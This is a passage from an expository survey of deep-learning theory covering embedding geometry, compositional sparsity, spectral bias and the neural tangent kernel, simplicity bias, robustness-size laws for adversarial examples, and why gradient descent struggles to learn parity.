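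In GPT-2, 68 of 50,257 tokens failed the manifold test, as did between 33 and 54 tokens in each of three models with about seven billion weights. A few tokens in three of the four models also failed the fiber-bundle test. Only about one token in a thousand failed the manifold test, but passing it is not evidence for a manifold. A single connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere, yet at small distances the estimated dimensions for the middle half of GPT-2's tokens ranged from 20 to 531, which is stronger evidence against a manifold than the failed tests. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that a manifold with very sharp bends could also fail their tests. They suggest that some irregular points come from words with several uses, such as "monitor". They also expect prompts containing irregular tokens to get less stable answers, but they did not measure this.

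The problem also occurs outside text. *Exploring the Stratified Space Structure of an RL Game* (2025) describes a transformer that learned to play a coin-collecting game. Its embeddings did not form a manifold either, and their local dimension tended to jump shortly before the player reached a coin.

Most later work assumes a patchwork of locally smooth pieces instead of one global manifold. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) assumes a smooth manifold only within small neighborhoods of related tokens. *Manifold Bandits* (2026) interprets the criticism as directed at a single global manifold, since methods that compare neighbors need only local regularity. There is also a theoretical reason to expect a patchwork. Many researchers think that a model's internal states are sums of a few concept vectors chosen from a large set. If there are three concepts and at most two are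 active at once, in varying positive amounts, the possible states form three flat sheets that meet along edges, where there is no single tangent plane. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) works out this geometry for the general case.

*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the raw embeddings fail the test, but models the states that the transformer's later layers compute from them as a smooth manifold. The raw embeddings are still far from random. *Chaos in reason* (2026) estimated that the embeddings of a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens had a much lower dimension than random vectors in the same space.

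Nakada and Imaizumi's theorem allows data with edges and corners. If the data form a patchwork of pieces with different dimensions, the piece with the highest dimension sets the rate, so varying dimension is a bigger worry than lack of smoothness. These measurements also mostly concern single tokens. A text of a thousand tokens is a sequence of a thousand such points, and the set of all sensible texts could have a much higher dimension.

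### A tree of small functions

Even if images have an intrinsic dimension of only 26, the formula gives 10¹³ weights for an error of 0.1 when the target has two derivatives and no other structure. A target that breaks up into small steps can need far fewer weights.

Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016), in *Why and When Can Deep*, considered functions of eight inputs such as

f(x₁, …, x₈) = h₇(h₅(h₁(x₁, x₂), h₂(x₃, x₄)), h₆(h₃(x₅, x₆), h₄(x₇, x₈)))

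The inputs enter in pairs, the four results form two new pairs, and so on up to a single output. Each of the seven functions has only two inputs. If each has m derivatives, a small network can approximate it with about (1/ε)^(2/m) units, and a deep network can connect seven of these in the same tree. At an error of 0.1 and with one derivative, this comes to 7 × 100 = 700 units. A network with one hidden layer that must handle every function of eight inputs with one derivative needs about 10⁸. With 1,024 inputs, the tree needs about 100,000 units and the other network about 10^1,024. (As before, these figures leave out constant factors.)

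For this to work, errors must not grow too much from level to level. Suppose every small network is off by at most ε, and no h more than doubles an error in its inputs. Then the first level is off by at most ε, the second by at most 2ε + ε = 3ε, and the output by at most 6ε + ε = 7ε. Like the Lipschitz bound of a deep network, the error can grow exponentially with the number of levels, so either each h must amplify errors only slightly or the tree must have few levels.

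The same reasoning applies to any diagram of steps without loops. A step with k inputs and m derivatives needs about (1/ε)^(k/m) units. The total is the sum over all steps, so it depends mainly on the step that needs the most units. For example, |x² − y²| has a crease wherever x = y. It would need about (1/ε)² units if treated as a general two-input function with a crease, but only about 1/ε if treated as a smooth polynomial followed by the absolute value of one number. The network's wiring has to contain the diagram but doesn't have to match it exactly.

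Convolutional networks, long the standard design for images, are wired this way, with each unit taking input from only a small patch of the layer below. They also use the same weights at every position. To find out which feature matters more, Poggio and colleagues trained two five-layer versions on CIFAR-10, one with shared weights and one without. Both did much better than networks in which every unit takes input from the whole layer below. This suggests that most of the benefit comes from the small patches, though the comparison covers only one dataset.

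### Locality, symmetry and simple laws

Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, looked to physics to explain why real targets should have this form. They start from the logarithm of the probability of the data, which in physics corresponds to an energy. Energy formulas in physics tend to be polynomials of degree two to four. They are local, meaning that each quantity interacts directly only with its neighbors, and often symmetric, meaning that the same law holds at every place and time.

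A polynomial needs fewer parameters when only nearby inputs interact, and fewer still when the same law applies everywhere. For example, a general polynomial of degree two in 1,000 successive microphone readings has 501,501 coefficients. If only neighboring readings interact, 3,000 remain. If the law is also the same at every moment, four are enough: a constant, and one shared coefficient each for the readings, their squares, and the products of neighboring readings.

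Polynomials are cheap for networks because multiplication is. For any smooth σ whose second derivative at zero, c, is not zero,

uv ≈ [σ(u + v) + σ(−u − v) − σ(u − v) − σ(−u + v)] / (4c)

when u and v are small. With σ(z) = e^z and u = v = 0.1, the formula gives 0.01003 instead of 0.01. Shrinking the inputs and enlarging the output to match makes it as accurate as one likes, so four units always suffice, although the weights grow. Multiplying 20 numbers in pairs takes 19 multiplications, or about 76 units. Lin and colleagues proved that a single hidden layer needs at least 2²⁰, about a million.

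Lin and colleagues argue that depth helps because data are produced in a series of steps. In their example, the choice between cat and dog influences the animal's color and posture, these determine an image, and the image is then shifted, rescaled and set against a background. A classifier has to work backward from the pixels to the animal. Lin and colleagues proved that it can undo these steps one at a time without losing any of the information the pixels contain about whether the animal is a cat or a dog. The best classifier is therefore a composition of steps, like the process that produced the image.

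The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that networks can efficiently undo the simple steps that produced the data. Lin and colleagues call this plausible but do not prove it, and a simple step can be hard to undo. Multiplying two large prime numbers is quick, for example, but finding them from their product is not. Lin and colleagues also warn that simple laws can produce complicated data if some variables go unrecorded, and they expect text, drawings and music to follow more complex formulas than simple physical systems do. The argument is strongest for physical measurements and images, and is mostly an analogy for language.

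### Every fast program is a composition of small steps

A more general argument does not depend on physics. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call a function compositionally sparse if it can be built from small functions that each take at most a fixed number of inputs, and the number of small functions grows only polynomially with the number of inputs to the whole function. They prove that every function a computer can calculate in polynomial time is compositionally sparse.

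The proof uses a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time. The tape's contents after each step form one row of a table. Each entry depends only on the same cell and its two neighbors in the row above, along with the machine's internal state if the machine is at one of those cells. A run of 1,000 steps gives a table of about a million entries, and a fixed number of logic gates can compute each entry from the ones above it. Poggio (2025), in *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation*, replaces each gate with a tiny network. For bits x and y, ReLU(x + y − 1) computes "x and y", and 1 − x computes "not x". This turns any fast program into a network of polynomial size. When the program works on real numbers, the network receives their binary digits as inputs.

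The theorem covers nearly every function anyone would want to compute, so it can't explain why networks succeed on some problems and fail on others. Parity, for example, is compositionally sparse. The two-unit network ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) computes the parity of two bits, and a tree of 29 copies computes the parity of 30 bits with 58 ReLUs. Yet gradient descent found no solution for 30 bits in the experiment by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues.

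Danhofer and colleagues acknowledge this limit, citing a 1986 result by Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali about functions that are quick to compute but whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key. If such functions exist, as modern cryptography assumes, then no efficient method, gradient descent included, can learn every small circuit from inputs and outputs alone. But this result concerns the worst case. Many compositions are learnable, including some whose simple parts improve the prediction on their own, so that training can learn those parts one after another.

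Learning is also much easier when the data include the intermediate results, because each small function is then a separate problem with few inputs. In 2023 Eran Malach proved that even a linear next-token predictor can learn any efficiently computable function, given a suitable set of worked examples. When the data contain only questions and answers, the learner has to find the intermediate results itself. There is evidence that gradient descent can work out which inputs matter, but Danhofer and colleagues say it is an open question whether it can also find the small functions in the layers above.

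## Why training favors gradual variation

Two effects push a trained network toward functions that vary gradually. The first, called spectral bias, is that gradient descent removes errors that vary slowly across inputs before it removes those that vary rapidly. The second is that when many functions fit the training examples equally well, training usually ends on one of the less jagged ones.

### Why some errors shrink faster than others

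Let e_i be the error on training example i (the network's output minus the right answer), and let the loss be half the sum of the squared errors. One step of gradient descent with step size η then changes the output on example i by approximately

−η·(K_i1·e₁ + K_i2·e₂ + … + K_in·e_n)

K_ij is a sum over all the weights. Each term is the slope of the output on example i with respect to one weight, multiplied by the slope of the output on example j with respect to the same weight. K_ij is large when the weight changes that raise the output on one example also raise it on the other. The table of these numbers is the neural tangent kernel, which Arthur Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018.

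If two inputs are close together, their slopes nearly coincide, so K₁₂ is almost as large as K₁₁. Suppose K₁₁ = K₂₂ = 0.505 and K₁₂ = 0.495. When both outputs are too high by e, each falls by η·(0.505 + 0.495)·e, which is η·e. When one is too high by e and the other too low by e, the contributions nearly cancel, and each error shrinks by only 0.01·η·e. These two patterns of error are eigenvectors of the kernel, with eigenvalues 1 and 0.01. A training set of n examples has n such patterns. If the kernel stays fixed during training, each pattern shrinks independently of the others, and after t steps the error along pattern i is its starting value times

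(1 − η·λ_i)^t

where λ_i is the eigenvalue.

With a step size of 0.1, the shared error falls to 1% of its starting value in about 44 steps, while the opposing error takes about 4,600. Suppose the right answers are 1 and 0, and both outputs start at 0. After 44 steps the outputs are about 0.52 and 0.47, so the network has learned the average of the answers but almost nothing of their difference. After 4,600 steps they are about 0.995 and 0.005. The network can represent the sharp difference, but learning it takes about a hundred times longer than learning the average.

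In *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019) worked out the patterns for inputs spread evenly around a circle. For these inputs, the kernel depends only on the angle between two inputs, and the patterns are sine and cosine waves. For a very wide ReLU network with one hidden layer, the eigenvalue of a wave with k cycles falls as 1/k², so the learning time grows as k². They then measured how long real networks took to reach 5% error. The time grew as k^1.94 with one hidden layer, k^1.94 with five, and k^2.11 in a ten-layer residual network, where each layer adds a correction to its input. The proof requires a width that grows at least as the seventh power of the number of examples, which is about 10²¹ units for the 1,001 examples in the experiment. The deeper networks had 256 units per layer, so the k² law evidently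 holds far outside the conditions of its proof, at least for targets this simple.

How sharply learning slows as frequency rises depends on the activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit applies. *On the exact computation of linear frequency principle dynamics and its generalization* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, 2020) reports that the slowdown is polynomial or exponential, depending on how smooth that function is. ReLU has a kink, so its slowdown is polynomial, the milder of the two. Widening the network does not change this pattern, according to *Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs* (2026), because it shifts the eigenvalues but not the rate at which they fall with frequency.

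### Sine waves, digits and photographs

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019) named the effect in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*. They trained a six-layer ReLU network on 200 points from a sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies from 5 to 50 cycles in steps of 5. The network fitted the low frequencies first, even when the highest-frequency wave was ten times as strong as the lowest. When they changed the trained weights in random directions, the high frequencies deteriorated under much smaller changes than the low ones did. This suggests that high frequencies need finely tuned weights, which make up only a small part of all possible settings.

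Basri and colleagues trained a network on the sum of two waves, with 4 and 14 cycles. The network had fitted the 4-cycle wave after 50 passes through the data, but it needed about 22,000 to fit both. The k² law predicts that the 14-cycle wave should take only about 12 times as long as the 4-cycle wave, so the example illustrates the order of learning but doesn't match the predicted speed.

Learning gradual variation first helps when some of the training labels are wrong. Basri and colleagues randomly changed half the labels in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Accuracy on correctly labeled test images rose steeply, then fell as the network memorized the wrong labels. Rahaman and colleagues trained a network to tell two digits apart after adding a wave to the correct labels. A slow wave spoiled the result, but even a strong fast wave hardly affected the best result reached during training,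 because the network had learned the digits before it began to fit the wave. Stopping training at the right moment therefore filters out rapidly varying noise, but it would equally filter out rapid variation in the correct answers.

Photographs have too many pixels for a direct Fourier analysis of a classifier, so Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, blended one test image gradually into another, typically in 50 to 100 steps, and measured how rapidly the predicted probabilities varied along the way. During training on CIFAR-10, this variation decreased between images of the same class and increased between images of different classes. The contrast was larger in more accurate models, and it grew with more training data and better architectures. A similar trend appeared among ten ImageNet models.

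So a good classifier's output changes gradually within a class and steeply at the border between classes, like the narrow ramp that approximates a jump. A weakness of the method is that the midpoint between two photographs looks like a double exposure, which is unlike anything the classifier normally has to judge.

In a second test, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues added waves to the training labels. The models fitted low-frequency waves almost at once but had not fitted the highest-frequency ones after 250 passes through the data. Larger models fitted a given wave more readily. This is consistent with the theoretical result on width, since increasing all the eigenvalues would speed up learning at every frequency without changing the order in which the model learns them.

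### When the kernel moves

The derivation assumed a fixed kernel. This is a good approximation for extremely wide networks, whose weights barely move during training, but practical networks learn new internal features and their kernels change. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics* that the current kernel still determines exactly how the error shrinks at each moment, if the steps are very small. However, the initial eigenvalues no longer predict how long the network will take to learn a pattern, and the equation doesn't explain why smooth patterns should keep the large eigenvalues.

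Zhang and colleagues propose an explanation based on noise in training. Each step normally uses a small random batch of examples, so the weights move partly at random. This movement tends to lead the network to functions that many different weight settings produce. A ReLU network bends only at its creases, and a smooth change to its function requires little rearrangement of them. Under the paper's statistical assumptions, more weight settings therefore allow smooth changes than any other kind, and the kernel tends to give smooth changes its largest eigenvalues.

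Noise can be only part of the explanation, because Rahaman and colleagues removed batch noise by using the whole training set at every step, and their networks still learned low frequencies first. The mechanism described here requires noise, and the theory assumes that this noise is equally strong in every direction. Ordinary batch noise doesn't fit that assumption, though training with very noisy labels comes close.

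"Low frequency" is shorthand for the patterns that training favors. *Spectral methods* (2026) notes that these patterns are Fourier waves if the kernel depends only on the displacement between inputs and the data are uniform. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) argues that, in very deep networks, learning favors the main directions of variation in the dataset, whatever their frequency. One of its examples replaces a single input x with many waves sin(wx + b), where the values of w scatter around μ. The usual preference for low frequencies appears when μ = 0, but with a larger μ, the kernel's largest eigenvalues belong to frequencies near μ. Fourier features, which a later section describes, re-encode inputs to exploit this effect.

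The shape of the data also affects how easily a network learns high frequencies. Rahaman and colleagues found that learning them is easier when the data lie on a more convoluted manifold. If a curve winds back and forth through the input space, a target function can oscillate rapidly along the curve while varying slowly through the surrounding space.

Despite these gaps, the kernel account remains standard, and *Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures* (November 2026) calls it the dominant theoretical framework. Researchers disagree less about the effect itself than about whether it is desirable. *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent Toward the Rich Learning Regime* (2026) describes spectral bias as helpful regularization in some tasks but a hindrance in science and engineering, where the fine detail is often what matters.

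### The cheapest curve through the points

Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019) studied ReLU networks with one input and one hidden layer in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?* They worked out which function results if training fits every example while keeping the weights as small as possible. They measured the weights' size as half the sum of their squares, leaving out the offsets.

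A single unit contributes a·ReLU(w·(x − b)) to the output, at a cost of (a² + w²)/2. Doubling w and halving a leaves the function unchanged, so the cheapest version has a and w of equal size, and it costs |a·w|. That is also the change of slope at the unit's bend. The bends of a function therefore cost as much as the total change in its slope, however many units share the work. A second term accounts for the overall tilt, and the full cost of a function f is the larger of

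∫|f″(x)| dx and |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)|

where f′ is the slope and f″ its rate of change.

The earlier example had the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), and two functions that fit them: the line y = x and the wiggly curve y = x + sin(πx). Every network that fits these points with the lowest penalty follows the line between 0 and 2. A single ReLU does this with a penalty of 1. The slope of the wiggly curve changes by a total of 4π, about 12.6, over the same interval. In general, joining neighboring points with straight lines achieves the lowest penalty.

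More than one function can achieve the minimum cost. A slope that rises from 1 to 3 has the same cost whether it changes at a corner or gradually. Savarese and colleagues trained networks with 20 and 100 hidden units on the same ten points, and both reached the minimum of 4.35 with visibly different curves.

The theorem covers training with a penalty on large weights. Without one, Luo and colleagues (2020) found that a very wide ReLU network with one input fits the data with straight lines, rounder curves called cubic splines, or a mixture, depending on the starting weights. This may be why a deep network that Basri and colleagues trained on data with a gap filled the gap with a slow wave instead of a more direct curve. "Simple" can mean little bending or little high-frequency content, and the simplest curve by one measure is not always the simplest by the other. For several inputs, Ongie,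 Willett and colleagues (2019), in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, derived a similar but more complicated formula, which involves derivatives of order d + 1 for d inputs.

A problem from physics shows how much such a preference can contribute. In a conformal field theory, which describes systems such as a magnet at its critical temperature, a correlator measures how strongly fluctuations at different points go together. For points on a line, it reduces to a function G of one number z between 0 and 1 that satisfies

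G(z) = (z/(1 − z))^(2Δ)·G(1 − z)

where Δ is a known constant. The equation ties the right half of the curve to the left half but leaves the left half almost entirely free. Ghosh, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I Introduction and Applications*, trained small networks to satisfy it, supplying only Δ, the behavior near z = 0 and the value at a single point. Infinitely many functions meet these conditions. Across a wide range of theories, the networks came within a few percent of the physically correct one.

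This worked because the correct functions appear to be among the smoothest solutions. Polynomials with a penalty on rapid variation also did well, but someone had to choose the penalty's strength, and the best value differed from case to case. The networks used smooth activation functions because ReLU gave less accurate results.

### Past the last example

The straight-line solution stays straight beyond the data. For the function x² with examples at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, the slopes between neighboring points are 1, 3 and 5. The formula of Savarese and colleagues implies that every network fitting these points with the smallest possible weight norm has a final slope between 4 and 5. At x = 10, such a network outputs between 37 and 44, but the correct value is 100.

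Larger ReLU networks with many inputs have the same limitation, whatever the training method. They have finitely many creases, so a straight path away from the data eventually crosses the last one, and beyond it the output changes at a constant rate. If S-shaped units replace the ReLUs, the output eventually levels off. Neither kind of network can continue a parabola or a repeating wave indefinitely, however closely it fits the examples. More data from the same range doesn't help, because the missing information is about the rule's form, not its values.

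### Simplicity before training

Part of the preference exists before gradient descent begins. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) set the weights of a small ReLU network at random, up to ten billion times, and recorded which function it computed each time. The network took seven bits as input and returned one, so there were 128 possible inputs and 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions, nearly all of which the network could express.

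Some functions came up again and again, whereas if all functions were equally likely, the same one would almost never come up twice. All the common ones were simple, meaning that a standard compression method could shorten the list of their 128 outputs considerably. The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(89·r), or roughly 1% for the most common one. If this rule holds for all the functions, their probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. That is an extrapolation, since ten billion samples can reveal only about the first ten of those orders.

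Such an extreme preference is necessary because complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones. Roughly 2^K functions need a description of K bits. When a network is trained on 64 of the 128 inputs, 2⁶⁴ functions fit the training data, and one picked at random does no better than chance on the other inputs. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, showed that in ordinary networks the probability of a function falls roughly as 2^(−K). This cancels the growth in the number of functions, so the network has a real chance of learning a simple one.

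They then weakened the preference for simple functions. In networks with tanh units (a smooth S-shaped function), larger random starting weights make complex functions more likely. With starting weights eight times as large, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but this was no longer enough to offset how few of them there are. After training to zero error on the same 64 inputs, these networks did significantly worse on unseen inputs when the target was simple. When the target was very complex, both versions did badly.

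This is better evidence than a correlation, because the task and the architecture stayed the same. Larger starting weights also change the course of training, however, so the comparison does not isolate the preference completely. And rules on seven bits are a long way from photographs, although Valle Pérez and colleagues found a similar link between probability and simplicity in a convolutional network labeling 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. (On longer bit strings the preference takes the form of low sensitivity, which the next section covers.)

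Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) found in *Neural Redshift* that whether a neural network tends toward simple functions depends on its components. They gave networks with two inputs random weights and measured the frequencies in the output. ReLU networks produced low frequencies at every depth and weight size. With tanh, sine or bell-shaped units, greater depth and larger weights made the functions far more complex. Width had no effect on complexity, residual connections reduced it, and multiplying internal values by one another, as attention does, increased it.

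Ghosh and colleagues found ReLU to be the rougher choice, but they measured something different. A ReLU network has corners but rarely oscillates, even with large weights, while a tanh network with moderate weights has neither corners nor oscillations.

Teney and colleagues also tested a complex target. The inputs were lists of whole numbers from 0 to 15, and the label depended on the remainder after dividing their sum by M. A ReLU network solved the task for M = 10. For M = 7 and M = 4, where the label changes more often as the sum grows, it fitted the training data perfectly but failed to generalize to new inputs. Some networks with other activation functions solved all three versions once the researchers scaled up the numbers entering each unit by the right amount. Others failed at every scale, so matching the complexity of the target is not enough.

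A preference for simplicity can also lead a network to learn the wrong rule. In another experiment, each image showed a digit next to a colored band, and both predicted the answer in the training data. Networks with a strong preference for simple functions relied on the color. Those with a moderate preference learned the most about the digit, and those with a very weak one learned less about it. At the extreme, Teney and colleagues built a network with no preference among frequencies. Gradient descent could train it, but it was practically useless on new inputs.

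Transformers show the same tendency. An untrained GPT-2 generates repetitive, compressible sequences, and replacing its activation function with tanh or sine makes them more complex.

Smoothness is only one of the preferences an architecture can build in. Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2026), in *An analytic theory of convolutional neural network inverse problems solvers*, studied networks that remove noise or blur from images. The function with the lowest average error over noisy versions of the training images is a weighted average of those images. This function is smooth, but when there is little noise it returns the training image closest to the input. Nguyen and colleagues then required each output pixel to depend only on a small surrounding patch, using the same rule at every position. The best function under this restriction assembles new images from patches of the training images. Its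 outputs typically matched those of trained networks to within about 6% of the brightness range. These networks can restore unfamiliar images because they work locally, and smoothness alone would not have been enough.

### Smooth fits need many weights

A function can change gradually almost everywhere and still be steep in a few places. This is one way to understand adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered very slightly to change a network's answer. For example, a network can label an altered photograph of a cat "dog" even though the photograph looks the same to a person.

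The Lipschitz constant limits such attacks. If the score for "cat" exceeds the score for "dog" by m, and the difference between the two scores has Lipschitz constant L, then moving the image a distance less than m/L cannot make "dog" overtake "cat". But small changes to many pixels add up. Changing each of the 150,528 values in a photograph by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves it a distance of 3.9. Even with a Lipschitz constant of 1, the difference between the scores could change by as much as 3.9.

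Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a network needs a great many weights to fit noisy data without becoming steep. Suppose that n examples with d inputs each have partly random answers, and that a network with p weights fits them more closely than the randomness should allow. Then, leaving out constants and logarithms, its Lipschitz constant is at least

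√(n·d/p)

The proof is a counting argument. When inputs have many dimensions d, a function with a small Lipschitz constant L takes nearly the same value at almost all of them. The chance that it lies well away from its average at a random input is at most about e^(−d/L²). To match n random labels of +1 and −1, a function has to lie well away from its average at many of the n inputs, so the chance that a given function fits all the labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A network with p weights of limited size can produce only about e^p noticeably different functions. Unless p is at least about nd/L², probably none of them fits, and solving for L gives the bound.

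MNIST has 60,000 images of 784 pixels each. A network with 60,000 weights is about large enough to fit them, but if the assumptions hold with d = 784, its Lipschitz constant must be at least about 28. Lowering it to 1 would take about 47 million weights. The bound is close to the best possible, because a function with one smooth bump around each example fits the data with about n·d adjustable numbers and a small Lipschitz constant.

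Bubeck and Sellke suggest that adversarial examples may persist simply because networks are too small, though they call their estimates "highly speculative". In a 2018 experiment by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, networks trained to resist attacks on MNIST digits jumped from about 10% to 90% accuracy under attack at around 200,000 weights, and reached 95% at about 3 million. If the effective dimension of the digits is between 15 and 150, Bubeck and Sellke's law puts the number of weights needed for robustness at one to ten million. For ImageNet, they estimate 10 to 100 billion weights, while the robust models of the time had between 100 million and a billion.

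The ImageNet figure depends almost entirely on the assumed dimension. With the 26 to 43 dimensions that Pope and colleagues estimated, 14 million images would require only 400 to 600 million weights, and networks of that size already existed. Those estimates are probably too low, and Bubeck and Sellke give a reason why the relevant dimension could be higher, but the prediction remains uncertain by a factor of a hundred or more. The law also gives only the minimum size a network needs to fit the data smoothly. Training a larger network may still not produce a smooth fit.

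Bubeck and Sellke's result applies only to networks that fit the random part of the answers, so stopping training before that point avoids it. The result also doesn't restrict the average slope. They note that a function can fit the data even if its average squared slope is exponentially small, as long as it is steep somewhere. A network can therefore look smooth on ordinary test images even though an attacker can find the steep places by searching for them.

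Later work has relaxed the assumptions. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists an extension from squared error to the losses that classifiers commonly use. In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) dropped the condition on how the inputs are distributed, which removes the dimension factor and weakens the bound to √(n/p). They also proved a bound of about n^(1/d) for networks of any size. With ten inputs and ten billion examples, this bound is about 10, again ignoring constants. Examples this crowded have close neighbors with different noisy answers, and any function that passes through both has to be steep.

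## Parity and other functions that depend on every input

The Lipschitz constant is a poor guide to how hard a function is to learn when its inputs are bits. Flipping one bit moves a string a distance of 1 and changes its parity by 1, between even (0) and odd (1). A rule that returns the first bit also changes by 1 when that bit flips. Both rules have a Lipschitz constant of 1, but gradient descent learns the first-bit rule easily and may never learn parity. The rules differ in how many of the possible flips change the output, which is all of them for parity and only one for the first-bit rule.

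A function's sensitivity at a given string is the number of single-bit flips that change the output, and its average sensitivity is the mean over all strings. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, describe sensitivity as a discrete counterpart of smoothness. The first-bit rule has a sensitivity of 1, while the parity of n bits has a sensitivity of n, the highest possible, because every flip changes the answer.

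Majority, which returns whichever bit value is more common, lies in between. With 101 bits, flipping one bit can change the result only if the count is 51 to 50, and then only if the bit is one of the 51. About 16% of strings have a 51 to 50 split, so the average sensitivity is about 8.

| Function of n bits | Average sensitivity | With 101 bits |
|---|---|---|
| First bit | 1 | 1 |
| Majority | about 0.8·√n | 8 |
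| A typical random function | n/2 | 50.5 |
| Parity | n | 101 |

Sensitivity is closely related to frequency. If +1 stands for the bit 0 and −1 for the bit 1, the parity of a set of bits is their product, and every function of bits is a weighted sum of such products. The majority of three bits, for example, is

½·(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)

The products play the part that waves play for continuous inputs, and the number of bits in a product, its degree, corresponds to the frequency. For a function with outputs of ±1, multiplying each squared weight by its degree and adding up the results gives the average sensitivity. Here that is 3 × ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 3 = 1.5. A preference for low sensitivity can therefore be seen as the version of spectral bias that applies to bits, as Hahn and Rofin (2024) note in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*

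### A gradient that barely depends on the answer

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network on a 30-bit parity, and it failed to learn the rule in 50,000 steps. The network had 300 ReLUs in its hidden layer, though 45 are enough to represent any parity on 30 bits. There are 2³⁰ such parities, one for each subset of the 30 positions.

Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all strings. For example, the product of x₁x₂ and x₁x₃ is x₂x₃, because x₁² is always 1. This product is +1 where the two parities agree and −1 where they disagree, and each happens for half the strings. So if the hidden subset has 15 bits, a guess with 14 of them right and one wrong is correct on half the strings, the same as a guess with none of them right.

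The gradient has the same problem. Let p be the network's output on a string, h the right answer, and g the slope of the output with respect to one weight. If the loss is half the squared error, its slope with respect to that weight is

(average of p·g) − (average of h·g)

where the averages run over all strings. Only the second term depends on the hidden subset, and it measures the correlation between g and the target. Since the 2^n parities are mutually uncorrelated, they behave like perpendicular axes. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of g's correlations with all of them add up to the average of g². The slope g can therefore correlate strongly with a few parities, but not with most of them.

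Adding this up over all the weights gives the bound of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues. If G² is the average squared length of the output's gradient, the part of the loss gradient that varies with the hidden subset has a mean square of at most

G²/2^n

For 30 bits, 2^n is about a billion, so this part is typically about 1/33,000 the size of G. A gradient estimated from a random batch of B examples has an error of roughly G/√B, so the batch would need about a billion examples to reduce the error to the size of this part. For 100 bits, this part is about 10⁻¹⁵ of G.

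The bound holds for any architecture, so making a network wider or deeper does not avoid it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a similar result for continuous inputs x, drawn from a bell curve or another smooth distribution, and targets such as cos(v·x), a wave along a hidden direction v. The longer v is, the faster the target oscillates. As the frequency and the number of inputs grow together, the gradient's dependence on v shrinks exponentially, even though every such target is differentiable everywhere.

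### Easy parts that are hard to learn together

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also built a parity problem from pictures. Each input is a set of k pictures, each 28 by 28 pixels and showing a straight line that slopes up or down. The label is the parity of the number of downward-sloping lines. One convolutional network scores each picture, and a second network combines the scores to predict the label.

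In end-to-end training, the only feedback was the final label. This worked for one or two pictures, but with three or more the network made no progress in 20,000 steps. In decomposed training, the first network also received the correct slope of each line, and the system learned the task in 2,500 steps for every number of pictures tested, up to four. The architecture was the same in both cases, and recognizing a slope and computing the parity of three or four bits are each easy to learn separately.

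Suppose the untrained network's score for each picture has a correlation of 0.1 with the slope of the line. The product of three such scores has a correlation of only 0.001 with the final label. Getting better at one picture hardly reduces the final error while the network still can't recognize the other two. With the intermediate labels, the network gets a full-strength training signal from each picture, however poorly it recognizes the others.

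Measurements at the start of training fit this explanation. With three or more pictures, the useful part of the end-to-end gradient was so small compared with the variation between examples that noise and rounding could hide it completely. Every picture counts in this task, so the network only has to learn the feature that turns a picture into a bit, but taking the parity of the bits leaves little usable information about that feature in the gradient.

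### What averages cannot reveal

An ordinary algorithm can easily find a hidden parity. Each example gives an equation about which positions count. Suppose the strings have three bits, and let v₁, v₂ and v₃ be 1 for positions in the subset and 0 for the others. If 110 has the label "odd", then v₁ + v₂ is odd. If 011 is "even", then v₂ + v₃ is even, and if 100 is "odd", then v₁ = 1. So v₂ and v₃ are both 0, and only the first position counts. Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving linear equations, can solve such equations for any number of bits. For 30 bits, slightly more than 30 random examples are usually enough, and solving the equations takes roughly 30³, or 27,000, simple operations.

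Gaussian elimination combines individual examples exactly, whereas gradient descent works with averages. Michael Kearns formalized this difference in the 1990s with the statistical-query model, in which a learner can only request the average of some quantity over all inputs, and each reply may contain a small error. A gradient is a list of such averages. Kearns proved that no learner of this kind can find hidden parities with a polynomial number of queries.

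Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* that ReLU networks whose width is proportional to n can represent every parity of n bits, but gradient descent cannot learn all of them in polynomially many steps. This result assumes that each step uses the gradient averaged over all inputs. Similar results for small random batches need limits on the batch size and on the precision of the gradients. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) states one for gradients with a small error. If the hidden subset is large enough, any method that makes polynomially many gradient queries can end up doing almost no better than a constant guess.

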